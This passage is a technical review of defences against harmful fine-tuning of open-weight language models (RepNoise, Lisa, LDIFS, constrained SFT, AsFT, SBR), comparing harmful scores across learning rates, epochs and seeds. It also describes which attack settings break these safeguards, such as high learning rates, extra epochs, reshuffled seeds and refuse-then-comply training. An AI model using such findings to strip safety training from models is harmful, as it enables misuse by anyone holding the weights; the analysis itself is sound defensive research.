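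ℓ_stability + a · ℓ_noise − b · ℓ_ascent

where a and b are weights that the defender chooses.

- **ℓ_stability** is the model's error on safe answers to harmful questions. Keeping it low preserves the model's ability to write normally.
- **ℓ_ascent** is the error on harmful answers. The minus sign means that training raises it. Rosati and colleagues apply the model's output layer to the activations of every layer, so this term makes harmful words less likely throughout the network. They take the logarithm of the average because the raw error can grow large enough to swamp the other terms.
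- **ℓ_noise** is the distance between the activations on harmful answers and random Gaussian noise, averaged over all layers.

The last two terms skip the words of the question itself, which the model still has to understand in order to refuse.

To measure the distance from noise, RepNoise uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples. In its standard form,

MMD² = mean k(z, z′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 · mean k(z, n)

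where z and z′ are activations, n and n′ are samples of noise, and k is a similarity score that is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, an activation is on average as close to a noise sample as to another activation, and the terms cancel.

However, a low MMD does not guarantee that the information is gone, because MMD compares the overall distribution of activations with the distribution of noise. The activations could be distributed like noise overall while each harmful sentence still maps to its own fixed point, from which later layers could recover the sentence.

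Rosati and colleagues also prove that the starting weights that minimise I(X; Z) minimise the probability that training will reach a harmful model. Their proof uses a simplified model of training without randomness, and assumes that a higher harmful loss makes a harmful model harder to reach. The formula contains no learning rate, so it cannot predict the setting at which the defence will fail.

### The main test

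Rosati and colleagues defended Llama-2-7b-chat with one pass over 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. They then fine-tuned the model for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers. They chose learning rates of 3e-5 and above because lower rates did not make even the undefended model harmful.

The table shows the average probability of harm that a classifier gave to each model's answers to 300 harmful questions. Every model scored 0.05 before the attack. "Adversarial loss" is a defence with the stability and ascent terms but no noise term. In Security Vectors, a fine-tuning-stage defence, the provider trains a LoRA adapter on harmful data and keeps it switched on during the user's training, so that the model has little left to learn from harmful examples.

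| Learning rate | Harmful examples | No defence | Vaccine | Adversarial loss | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e-5 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 3e-5 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 6e-5 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 6e-5 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 8e-5 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
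| 8e-5 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Vaccine and adversarial loss helped only against the weakest attacks, and Security Vectors became less effective each time the learning rate rose. RepNoise's score barely changed. The noise term seems to matter most against stronger attacks. When the researchers removed it, the score was 0.08 against the weakest attack but 0.71 against the strongest. Removing the ascent term instead gave 0.77 even against the weakest attack, which was worse than no defence.

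The defence and the attack used the same harmful examples, which favours the defender. This overlap may not matter much, because scores stayed at or below 0.14 when Rosati and colleagues left whole categories of harm out of the defence and attacked with those. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data for the defence and the attack.

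RepNoise did little damage to the model's general abilities, lowering its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.46 to 0.45. The defended model also learned five harmless tasks (turning text into structured data) as well as the undefended one at a learning rate of 8e-5, so the defence does not work by blocking all learning at that rate. It did make the model more cautious, reducing full compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous from 88% to 71%.

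### Does the information go?

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's strength to its depth, meaning it changes the whole network, not just the last few layers. Their best evidence comes from freezing some layers while training the defence.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 3e-5, 1,000 examples | 3e-5, 10,000 examples | 6e-5, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
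| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The early layers are clearly necessary, and a general shortage of trainable weights can't explain this, since freezing layers 20 to 31 did no harm. Oddly, freezing only the last layer raised the score to 0.67 in the attack with 10,000 examples, though this may be chance.

RepNoise also made harmful text less likely at every layer, while adversarial loss did so mostly in the last layers. This is weaker evidence, because RepNoise's ascent term directly trains the model to make harmful text less likely at every layer.

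A defence can change a model's early layers without removing information from them. To test for removal, Rosati and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's activations whether a text was harmful. For the RepNoise model in the main test, the probe's average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than for the original model, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier version with a different weight setting showed a clearer drop in probe accuracy but was a worse defence, with a score of 0.65 after the strongest attack. However, the probe detects only whether a text is harmful, so a model could lose the details of how to do something harmful without any change in the probe's accuracy.

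Fine-tuning on harmless data is a more direct test, because it can't teach the model the harmful material again. Qi, Wei and colleagues trained the released RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues had also seen signs of this. After training on the obedient-agent conversations described earlier, a RepNoise model's answers averaged 3.4 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, against 4.2 for the undefended model. After training on Alpaca, the RepNoise model was slightly more harmful than the undefended one, at 2.13 against 1.68.

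RMU, the knowledge-removal method that TAR's developers used for comparison, also scrambles activations and has a similar weakness. According to the LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations restores much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many training steps a model needed to reach 60% accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. At a learning rate of 1e-5, undefended Llama-3.1-8B took 20 steps and a RepNoise version took 30. A model whose developers had filtered such material out of its pre-training data was still below 60% after 510 steps. At 3e-5, the filtered model took about 126 steps and the RepNoise model about 33. The comparison is rough because the filtered model has a different base, which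 learns little at rates below 1e-5. At 1e-6, the RepNoise model stayed below 60% for all 510 steps, while the undefended model reached it in 93. At 5e-6, the RepNoise model reached it within about 40 steps.

### Where the defence breaks

Rosati and colleagues looked for attacks that would defeat RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-chat. They found that fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 3e-4 did so, raising the score to 0.74. They report that the defence held at all lower learning rates for one epoch. With two epochs on 10,000 examples, it failed at 8e-5 and above.

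The rule about how far weights can move does not explain both failures. Two epochs at 8e-5 allow the same maximum movement as one epoch at 1.6e-4, which is within the range of learning rates at which a single epoch reportedly fails to break the defence. Repeating the examples may weaken the defence in some way besides allowing more movement, or the difference may be due to chance.

An attacker can't raise the learning rate indefinitely. Rosati and colleagues found that rates above 8e-4 ruined the model's text, which would leave a fairly narrow range, from 3e-4 to 8e-4, for a useful one-epoch attack. The upper limit is uncertain, because their learning-rate sweep already shows garbled text at 5e-4, with or without the defence. The limit also depends on the model and the training method. In a LoRA test by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss reached the attacker's target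 at 1e-3 without collapsing.

Garbled text also makes the defence's good scores harder to interpret. In the same sweep, the RepNoise model scored 0.00 at learning rates of 4e-5 and 7e-5, but its text was disfluent at both, while the undefended model remained fluent and harmful. A developer releasing open weights may accept a model that loses fluency under attack, but that is different from a model that keeps refusing. Rosati and colleagues note that very low scores on other models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, were also often due to disfluent text.

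RepNoise can fail even at a low learning rate if the attack uses different data from the defence. When a model defended with BeaverTails data was fine-tuned on 100 questions from HEx-PHI for 25 epochs, at a starting learning rate of 2e-5, its harmfulness score rose to 0.74. The same attack with BeaverTails questions reached only 0.06. With batches of 64, the run takes about 50 steps, so no weight could move more than about 0.0005. RepNoise withstood the strongest attack in the main test, which allowed at least a hundred times as much movement. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence data lowered the score to 0.01, but a defender has to know which data to add.

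### What one seed can show

A random seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the noise that RepNoise samples. Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 for their main results and tried two others.

| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6e-5, 1,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 8e-5, 1,000 examples | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 8e-5, 10,000 examples | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

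The paper reports conflicting results for seed 17. In these figures, the defence with seed 17 fails after one epoch at 8e-5, even with 1,000 examples. In the discussion, the researchers write that it held for up to three epochs at 8e-5, and for one epoch at every learning rate below the point where the model's text breaks down. In both accounts, seed 7 failed after one epoch at 8e-5 with 10,000 examples. One or two of the three seeds therefore failed at that setting, depending on which account of seed 17 is correct.

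Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and give it as their reason for not averaging over seeds in the main results. But without several runs, nobody can tell where the defence stops working. If the defence holds in a single run, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the attack breaks it for no more than 95% of seeds. Five successful runs would still allow a failure rate of up to about 45%. The reported limits of 3e-4 for one epoch and 8e-5 for two therefore describe one defended model, and another run of the same recipe could have quite different limits.

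The way the researchers chose their settings adds to the problem. They searched over the method's weights, learning rate and number of epochs, and they report the search results for the attack with 10,000 examples at 8e-5, which is also the strongest attack in the main table. Small changes to the defence made a large difference. Doubling its learning rate from 2e-5 to 4e-5 raised the score from 0.12 to 0.74, and a second epoch of defence training raised it to 0.78. When results vary this much, the best score in a large search is likely to be partly luck, and a fresh run would look worse.

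A defender can partly deal with this by training several models, attacking each one and releasing the one that holds up best. The attacker's seed is harder to deal with. The original attacks presented the data in a fixed order, so they had no randomness, but a real attacker can shuffle the data and try again. Qi, Wei and colleagues did this and broke the released model at learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged their main attacks on TAR over three seeds, which is better than a single run but can still hide one that succeeded. An attacker who has the weights can keep whichever attempt worked, so the highest score across seeds is a better guide to the risk than the average.

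## Penalising change during fine-tuning: Lisa, LDIFS and related methods

A provider that fine-tunes models on its own servers can defend a model during training, so it doesn't have to prepare for every attack beforehand. Most such defences add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its aligned state. Some penalise changes in the weights, and others penalise changes in the activations or the model's answers.

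### A penalty on one weight

How much a penalty helps depends on how long the training lasts. A made-up example with a single weight illustrates why. The weight w starts at 0, its aligned value. The user's task pulls it towards 1 with strength 1, and a penalty pulls it back towards 0 with strength ρ. With step size η, each training step is

w ← w − η [(w − 1) + ρw]

The table gives the final value of w without a penalty (ρ = 0) and with a penalty of strength 1.

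| Step size | Steps | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

After ten steps of size 0.01, the penalty has made almost no difference, because its gradient, ρw, starts at zero and stays small while w is small. The weight is still near 0 because it has taken so few steps, but someone who stopped the experiment here could wrongly credit the penalty for this.

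After 500 steps, the penalty holds the weight at 0.50, where the two pulls balance, instead of letting it approach 1. In general, a penalty of strength ρ makes the weight settle at 1/(1 + ρ), so it limits drift but doesn't prevent it. A penalty of strength 9 would lower the limit to 0.1, but the weight would move only a tenth of the way to the value that suits the user's task.

Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the balance point by 1 − η(1 + ρ), so the weight settles only if the step size η is below 2/(1 + ρ). A stronger penalty therefore needs smaller steps. With ρ = 1 and η = 1, the factor is −1, and the weight jumps between 0 and 1 forever. Without the penalty, the same step size would take it straight to 1, where it would stay. AdamW limits the size of each move, which stops the jumps from growing indefinitely, but a weight can still move back and forth across the balance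 point by roughly the learning rate.

### How Lisa works

Lisa, short for Lazy Safety Alignment, grew out of a simpler method that alternates between two datasets. Huang, Hu and colleagues, in *Lisa* (2024), first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, which gave it a harmful score of 33.9. They then fine-tuned it in rounds. Each round had K₁ steps on the safety data, followed by K₂ steps on the user's data. The aim was to solve

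min over w of f(w) + h(w)

where f is the loss on the safety data and h is the loss on the user's data, including any harmful examples in it.

Safety steps use the provider's computing time without teaching the model the user's task, so a provider would like to take few of them. But alternation worked poorly with few safety steps. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 51.6 without safety steps, 48.4 when 100 of every 1,000 steps used safety data, 46.0 when 500 did, and 37.3 when 900 did.

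To find out why, Huang and colleagues measured how far the weights moved between the end of one stretch of training and the end of the next. The 900/100 split had the smallest drift and the lowest safety loss. They suspected that large drift leaves the model suited to one dataset at the expense of the other. This comparison can't establish the cause, because the model with the least drift also had the most safety training.

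Lisa therefore adds a proximal term, a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and a reference set of weights. In round t, it solves two problems in turn:

1. On the safety data, find w̃ₜ₊₁, the weights that minimise f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖².
2. On the user's data, find wₜ₊₁, the weights that minimise h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖².

The reference is always the last switching point, which is the weights at the end of the previous stretch. By default, ρ is 1 and each round has 100 safety steps and 900 user steps. Lisa took about 8% longer per step than SFT and used about 3 GB more memory.

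Varying the penalty strength while keeping the same split between safety and user steps gives better evidence that drift matters. The harmful score was 49.0 without the penalty, 40.9 at ρ = 1 and 36.3 at ρ = 10. A very weak penalty of ρ = 0.01 did not help. Accuracy on SST2, the film-review task, fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lazy Safety Alignment for Large Language Models against Harmful Fine-tuning*, a preprint of the same work, prove that Lisa's training settles down under certain conditions. Both losses must be smooth, with a constant L that limits how fast their gradients change as the weights move. They must also satisfy a technical condition on their shape near a stationary point, and the sequence of weights must keep returning close to some limit. If ρ is greater than L, then

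‖∇f(w̃_T) + ∇h(w_T)‖ → 0 as the number of rounds T grows.

The pulls of the safety data and the user's data eventually cancel out. The shape of the loss functions determines how quickly this happens.

The proof assumes that each stretch of training finds an exact minimum of its problem, but in practice Lisa takes 100 or 900 steps with AdamW and then switches. Nobody knows L for a large language model, so a provider can't check whether ρ = 1 is large enough. The theorem also doesn't include the learning rate, so a provider can't use it to work out which learning rates are safe.

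The two gradients in the formula are also evaluated at different sets of weights. In the one-weight example, suppose the safety data pulls the weight towards 0 and the user's data pulls it towards 1, both with strength 1, and ρ is also 1. If each stretch runs until it settles, the weight eventually alternates between 1/3 after the safety steps and 2/3 after the user steps. It converges even though ρ only equals L here. The pulls at those two points are equal and opposite, as in the theorem. But the minimum of f + h is at 1/2, and Lisa deploys the model from the end of a user stretch, which is 2/3 here.

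Most importantly, the theorem does not guarantee that the final model is safe. The loss h includes the harmful examples, so the point of balance is a compromise between the safety data and the user's data, and it could be far from the aligned model.

### A reference point that moves

Because Lisa resets its reference at every switch, its penalty limits the drift in each stretch of training but doesn't directly limit the total drift. In the one-weight example, a penalty whose reference stays at 0 holds the weight at 0.50. If the reference instead moves to the weight's latest value after each stretch of user data, and there are no safety steps, the weight goes to 0.50, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1.

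Safety steps pull the weight back, but only slightly when there are few of them. With Lisa's split of 100 safety steps and 900 user steps, ρ = 1 and a step size of 0.001, the weight reaches 0.42 after one round and 0.85 after five, and levels off at 0.89. Raising ρ to 10 lowers that level to 0.62.

Lisa's original results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA, a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of five. They trained for 20 epochs throughout and varied the number of examples, 10% of which were harmful.

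| Examples | Steps | SFT harmful score | Lisa harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 44.7 | 34.8 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 51.0 | 34.9 |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 52.0 | 37.1 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 51.6 | 40.2 |

For about the first 12,000 steps, Lisa's model stayed almost as safe as before fine-tuning, but then its harmful score began to rise. As in the similar test of Booster, the number of harmful examples increased with the number of steps, so either could have caused the rise. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method developed to stop models forgetting old tasks, penalises distance from a fixed reference point, the aligned weights, throughout training. Its harmful score stayed between 40.4 and 41.8 at every dataset size, but its accuracy on SST2 never exceeded 17%, so the model had barely learned the task.

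Huang and colleagues also tested Lisa's proximal term without any safety steps. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, the model's harmful score was 32.3, slightly better than before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on SST2 was 87.3%, compared with 94.8% for full Lisa. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it got 4.2% right, about the same as a model trained only on safety data (4.3%), while full Lisa got 14.3%. They attribute the result to the term holding the model near its starting point, which suggests that the reference stayed fixed in this test. At this strength, the fixed penalty preserved safety by stopping the model from learning much, which SST2 alone would have partly hidden.

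Lisa also lowered GSM8K accuracy in most of the other tests. With Llama-2-7B, it lowered the harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8 and accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%. With Mistral-7B, however, it lowered the harmful score from 46.9 to 36.7 and raised accuracy from 24.3% to 28.0%. When all of the user's data was harmful, Lisa still had a lower harmful score than SFT, at 44.1 compared with 52.6.

Providers can also combine Lisa with Vaccine. With 10% harmful data, the combination had a harmful score of 32.3, compared with 40.2 for Lisa alone. Much of that difference existed before fine-tuning, when the Vaccine model scored 28.5. Fine-tuning raised the score by 3.8 points with the combination and by 6.3 with Lisa alone.

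All of these results come from a learning rate of 1e-5. They test long training to some extent, but they don't test large steps.

### LDIFS: keeping the activations in place

Two models can have different weights and behave in nearly the same way, so a penalty on weight change may block harmless changes. LDIFS instead penalises change in a model's features (its activations). Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues designed it to prevent what they call concept forgetting, where a model fine-tuned on one task gets worse at recognising things outside that task (*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, 2023). They had found that L2SP, a penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights, led to less forgetting than other ways of fine-tuning.

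A penalty of this type has the general form

task loss + λ × average over inputs x of Σ_l ‖φ_l(x; w) − φ_l(x; w₀)‖²

where φ_l(x; w) stands for the features that layer l produces for input x, w₀ for the starting weights, and λ for the strength of the penalty. LDIFS uses features from a fixed set of layers spread evenly through the network. Unlike Lisa, it keeps the same reference model throughout, so the reference can't drift along with the weights. It still has a ceiling like the one in the one-weight example, and λ determines how high that ceiling is.

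Mukhoti and colleagues point out that LDIFS also preserves any undesirable behaviour in the starting model. In a defence against harmful fine-tuning, the starting model is the aligned one and the aim is to preserve its refusals, but any weakness in its safety training will remain too.

LDIFS tries to keep changes in a model's activations small, whereas Vaccine prepares the model to tolerate them. Mukhoti and colleagues left large language models to future work, so the evidence on LDIFS as a safety defence comes from other researchers. The next section covers their comparison of LDIFS with Lisa at higher learning rates and over more epochs.

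### Constrained SFT: protecting the first few words

A penalty could interfere less with the user's task if it covered only the behaviour that matters most for safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer. They made a version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Training that changes little more than a model's opening words can therefore make it appear safe.

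Harmful fine-tuning also changes those words the most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Their defence, constrained SFT, reduces the effect of a training example on a token that has already become more likely than it was in the aligned model. For the token yₜ in position t, the loss is

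−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log r)

where r is the token's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the aligned model, σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

2 / (1 + r^βₜ)

Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely, so r = 10. With βₜ = 2, the multiplier is about 0.02, and training on the example almost stops raising that token's probability. With βₜ = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.89, which is close to normal training. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Setting it to 2 for every token was even safer, but cut accuracy on GSM8K to 2.1%.

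At the first step, r is 1 for every token, so the multiplier is also 1 and constrained SFT is identical to ordinary SFT. The constraint strengthens only as the model changes. Six ordinary steps are enough to destroy most of the model's safety, so a few large early steps can do this before the constraint becomes strong. Qi and colleagues therefore use a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The next table shows attack success rates with and without the warm-up. The first three rows are attacks described earlier, and the last is fine-tuning on SAMSum, a harmless set of conversations and their summaries.

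| Training data | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained SFT without warm-up | Constrained SFT with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient agent | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Magic words, in the prompt | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |

Without the warm-up, the constraint gave little protection against the obedient-agent data. On SAMSum, the warm-up provided almost all of the protection, and SFT with a warm-up was about as safe as the full defence. This is good evidence that the size of the first few steps matters, at least for these datasets.

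The warm-up probably has to change with the learning rate. Qi and colleagues used 2e-5 for Llama-2. If a provider raised the rate to 2e-4 and kept a ten-step warm-up, the first step would already be about as large as a full step at 2e-5. A longer warm-up might fix this, but they didn't test one.

Longer training could be a problem for another reason. The multiplier in constrained SFT shrinks but never becomes negative, so the constraint slows a token's drift but doesn't reverse it, whereas a penalty on distance would pull the token back. Adam could also undo some of the slowing, because it divides each step by the size of recent gradients, and if the gradients stayed small for long enough, the steps would grow again. The attacks with harmful examples lasted 25 epochs, but with batches of 64 examples each epoch had only two steps, and 50 steps is too few for this effect to appear.

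Constrained SFT reduced performance only slightly on most of the harmless tasks. On SAMSum, its summary quality score was 50.1, compared with 51.7 for SFT. The loss was larger on GSM8K, where Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT did not lose accuracy on that task.

### AsFT: restricting the direction of change

*AsFT*, short for Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning, penalises weight changes in some directions more than others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the alignment direction as the weights of an aligned model minus those of its version without safety training. They found that a model can move fairly far in this direction and stay safe, but quickly loses its safety when it moves in the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes. For Llama-2, the limits were 0.129 and 0.010 respectively on their scale.

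AsFT splits the weight change ΔW into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, then penalises the second part:

task loss + λ ‖C⊥ ΔW‖²

Here C⊥ is the operation that removes the part along the alignment direction. The default λ is 1, and Yang and colleagues report that values from 0.1 to 10 work well. The provider needs both the aligned and the unaligned model to calculate the direction, although a variant uses harmful data instead.

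In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly every change is almost at right angles to any given direction. Yang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.00063 between harmful updates and the alignment direction. Squaring this gives the share of an update's squared length that lies along that direction, which is less than a millionth. Even for random updates, the share is below one ten-thousandth. If the alignment direction is a single vector, as these measurements imply, AsFT penalises almost the whole of any ordinary update, so it would behave much like a fixed penalty on total distance from the aligned model.

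The paper's ablation does not rule this out. Penalising movement at right angles to the alignment direction lowered the harmful score, while penalising movement along it did not. But we would expect this result even if the alignment direction had no special role, because the first penalty covers nearly every direction and the second covers only one. A comparison with an ordinary distance penalty of the same strength would show whether the alignment direction matters.

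AsFT did well in tests at a learning rate of 5e-5, five times the rate in Lisa's experiments. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on AGNEWS, a news classification task, with 10% harmful data. They tested two versions of Lisa, labelled "base" and "aligned". Judging by the names and scores, the first seems to have started from the model without safety training and the second from the chat model.

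| Examples | SFT | Lisa-base | Lisa-aligned | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.4 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 17.6 | 27.2 | 16.8 | 4.0 |
| 1,500 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 19.6 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 16.8 | 25.2 | 22.0 | 1.6 |
| 2,500 | 12.4 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 4.0 |

With 1,500 examples or more, Lisa-aligned had a higher harmful score than SFT with no defence. Its score rose with every increase in the data until it matched Lisa-base's. We would expect this from a moving reference point, because over a long run the balance between the safety data and the user's data matters more than where the model started. If Lisa's safety data teaches weaker refusals than the chat model already had, the safety steps themselves could make the model less safe, which would explain why Lisa-aligned did worse than SFT.

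Lisa did better on other tasks. Averaged over four of them, the harmful score was 10.8 for Lisa-aligned, 6.9 for AsFT and 35.5 for SFT. AsFT also had the best average accuracy. On GSM8K, AsFT reached 26.0% and SFT 23.8%, but Qi and colleagues measured 25.5% for the same chat model before any fine-tuning. The model seems to have learned little mathematics in either run, so the GSM8K results provide little evidence about whether the penalty blocks learning.

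Yang and colleagues also varied the learning rate. AsFT kept harmful scores low over a wider range of learning rates than SafeInstr and BEA, two defences that add safety examples to the user's data. The comparison did not include Lisa or a plain distance penalty.

### Can training get around the penalty?

The weight in the one-weight example can only move towards its aligned value or away from it, but a real model with billions of weights can change in many ways while staying the same distance from its aligned weights. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that this redundancy lets harmful fine-tuning get around constraints on a model's internal state.

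They tested the idea by training a model on harmful examples while restricting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the aligned weights barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. The weights had moved around the aligned model instead of further away from it. Training on a harmless task normally moved them by more than 2, so even a limit too tight for ordinary fine-tuning didn't prevent harmful behaviour.

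Limiting activation changes failed in a similar way. From step 120 to step 480, the embedding drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. This is a problem for both LDIFS and weight-based methods, because a small average change in activations can still include the changes that turn refusals into harmful answers.

These tests show that a small distance doesn't guarantee safety. Distance still matters, since a tight enough limit would leave the aligned model unchanged. Lisa's test with the proximal term alone came close to that, and the model stayed safe but learned no mathematics. It is hard for a provider to find a limit that lets the model learn the user's task but still blocks the harmful one.

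Lu and colleagues also attacked the model through rank-1 LoRA adapters, in which each added matrix is the product of two vectors, B and A. They chose A at random and froze it, so that training could change only B. The attack succeeded in every trial, which they take as evidence that harmful directions are everywhere and that blocking a few of them won't help. The result does support the idea that there are many such directions, but training still had a lot of freedom, because B has one entry for each output of the layer, typically thousands.

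Their own defence, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), constrains the last activation before the model chooses a token. A language model gives each possible token a score,

score(t) = h · wₜ

where h is the final activation and wₜ is a fixed vector for token t. However the earlier layers change, they can affect the choice only through h. Before fine-tuning, SBR records the aligned model's h at the end of a few harmful questions, which Lu and colleagues call safety anchors. During fine-tuning, it minimises

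task loss + λ × average over anchors of ‖h_current − h_aligned‖²

with λ = 50. The main experiments use eight anchors, and Lu and colleagues report that a single one is enough to keep the harmful score below 10.

They compared SBR with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, using LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-5 for 20 epochs. Most of the datasets had 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. With a batch size of 32, a run on one of these datasets took about 640 steps. The scores are averages over four tasks.

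| Method | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.7 | 78.1% |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3% |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7% |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5% |
| Constrained SFT | 25.1 | 76.0% |
| SBR | 5.7 | 78.2% |

SBR was by far the safest and did not measurably reduce accuracy. In a longer test, it remained safe for 50 epochs, while the harmful scores of existing defences passed 30 within ten epochs. However, the main comparison used a low learning rate. SBR's penalty is also strong, and the one-weight example suggests that a strong penalty can make it hard for weights to settle when the steps are large.

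Redundancy should in principle be a problem for SBR too. Eight anchors fix the final activation for only eight questions, and LoRA trains millions of parameters, so there must be many ways to satisfy the penalty while answering other harmful questions. SBR probably works because the model handles many harmful questions in a similar way, so preserving its refusal of one helps preserve its refusal of others. The geometry doesn't guarantee this, so the result may not hold for other models and datasets. The anchors, the attacker's examples and the test questions all came from BeaverTails, though from separate parts of it, so harmful requests of a very different kind would be a harder test.

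SBR and constrained SFT may also share a weakness, because both mainly protect the start of the answer. SBR holds in place the activation that determines the first token, and constrained SFT constrains the first five tokens most strongly. The NOICE attack trains a model to refuse and then comply anyway, which leaves the opening of the answer intact. This training would incur little penalty under SBR, and most of the harmful text would come after the tokens that constrained SFT protects.

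## Four defences compared across learning rates and epochs

The papers that introduced Vaccine, RepNoise and Lisa each used their own data and training settings, which makes their results hard to compare. *Antidote* tested all three, together with LDIFS, under the same conditions, and varied the learning rate and the number of epochs. Its first author, Tiansheng Huang, had also led the work on two of the four defences, Vaccine and Lisa, but the paper also introduces a new defence, which looks better if the older ones fail.

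Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safe answers, using Vaccine, RepNoise or ordinary SFT. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA of rank 256 on 4,000 GSM8K mathematics problems and 1,000 harmful examples. Lisa and LDIFS act during fine-tuning, so their models started from the ordinary SFT alignment. The default run used a learning rate of 1e-4 for 20 epochs. The paper's appendix gives the learning rate for both stages as 5, which is far too large and is probably the batch size. If so, each epoch took 1,000 steps and the default run took 20,000.

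The figures below come from the preprint, which Huang and colleagues first posted in August 2024. When they presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025, they again concluded that a large learning rate or many epochs can easily defeat the existing defences.

### Raising the learning rate

Each cell in the table gives the harmful score after 20 epochs, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

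| Learning rate | SFT | Vaccine | RepNoise | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-7 | 52.8 (4.3%) | 46.5 (1.8%) | 52.5 (4.8%) | 52.3 (4.0%) | 53.2 (4.0%) |
| 1e-6 | 70.3 (14.0%) | 66.0 (10.9%) | 70.1 (12.6%) | 55.0 (5.7%) | 56.1 (4.8%) |
| 1e-5 | 80.1 (23.1%) | 79.4 (25.5%) | 79.0 (24.9%) | 64.4 (13.6%) | 59.0 (5.4%) |
| 1e-4 | 77.8 (21.9%) | 80.6 (24.2%) | 80.2 (23.5%) | 73.2 (21.9%) | 68.5 (6.1%) |
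| 1e-3 | 79.8 (23.3%) | 77.5 (25.8%) | 75.5 (24.7%) | 77.3 (24.7%) | 78.5 (14.1%) |

At a learning rate of 1e-3, every model gave unsafe answers to at least three-quarters of the harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues say on their project page that all the defences fail at a rate this high.

The starting model was already unsafe on about half the prompts, so the sweep doesn't measure how well these defences protect a model that refuses nearly everything. The high starting rate also limits the differences between methods to less than 30 points, since undefended training levels off at about 80.

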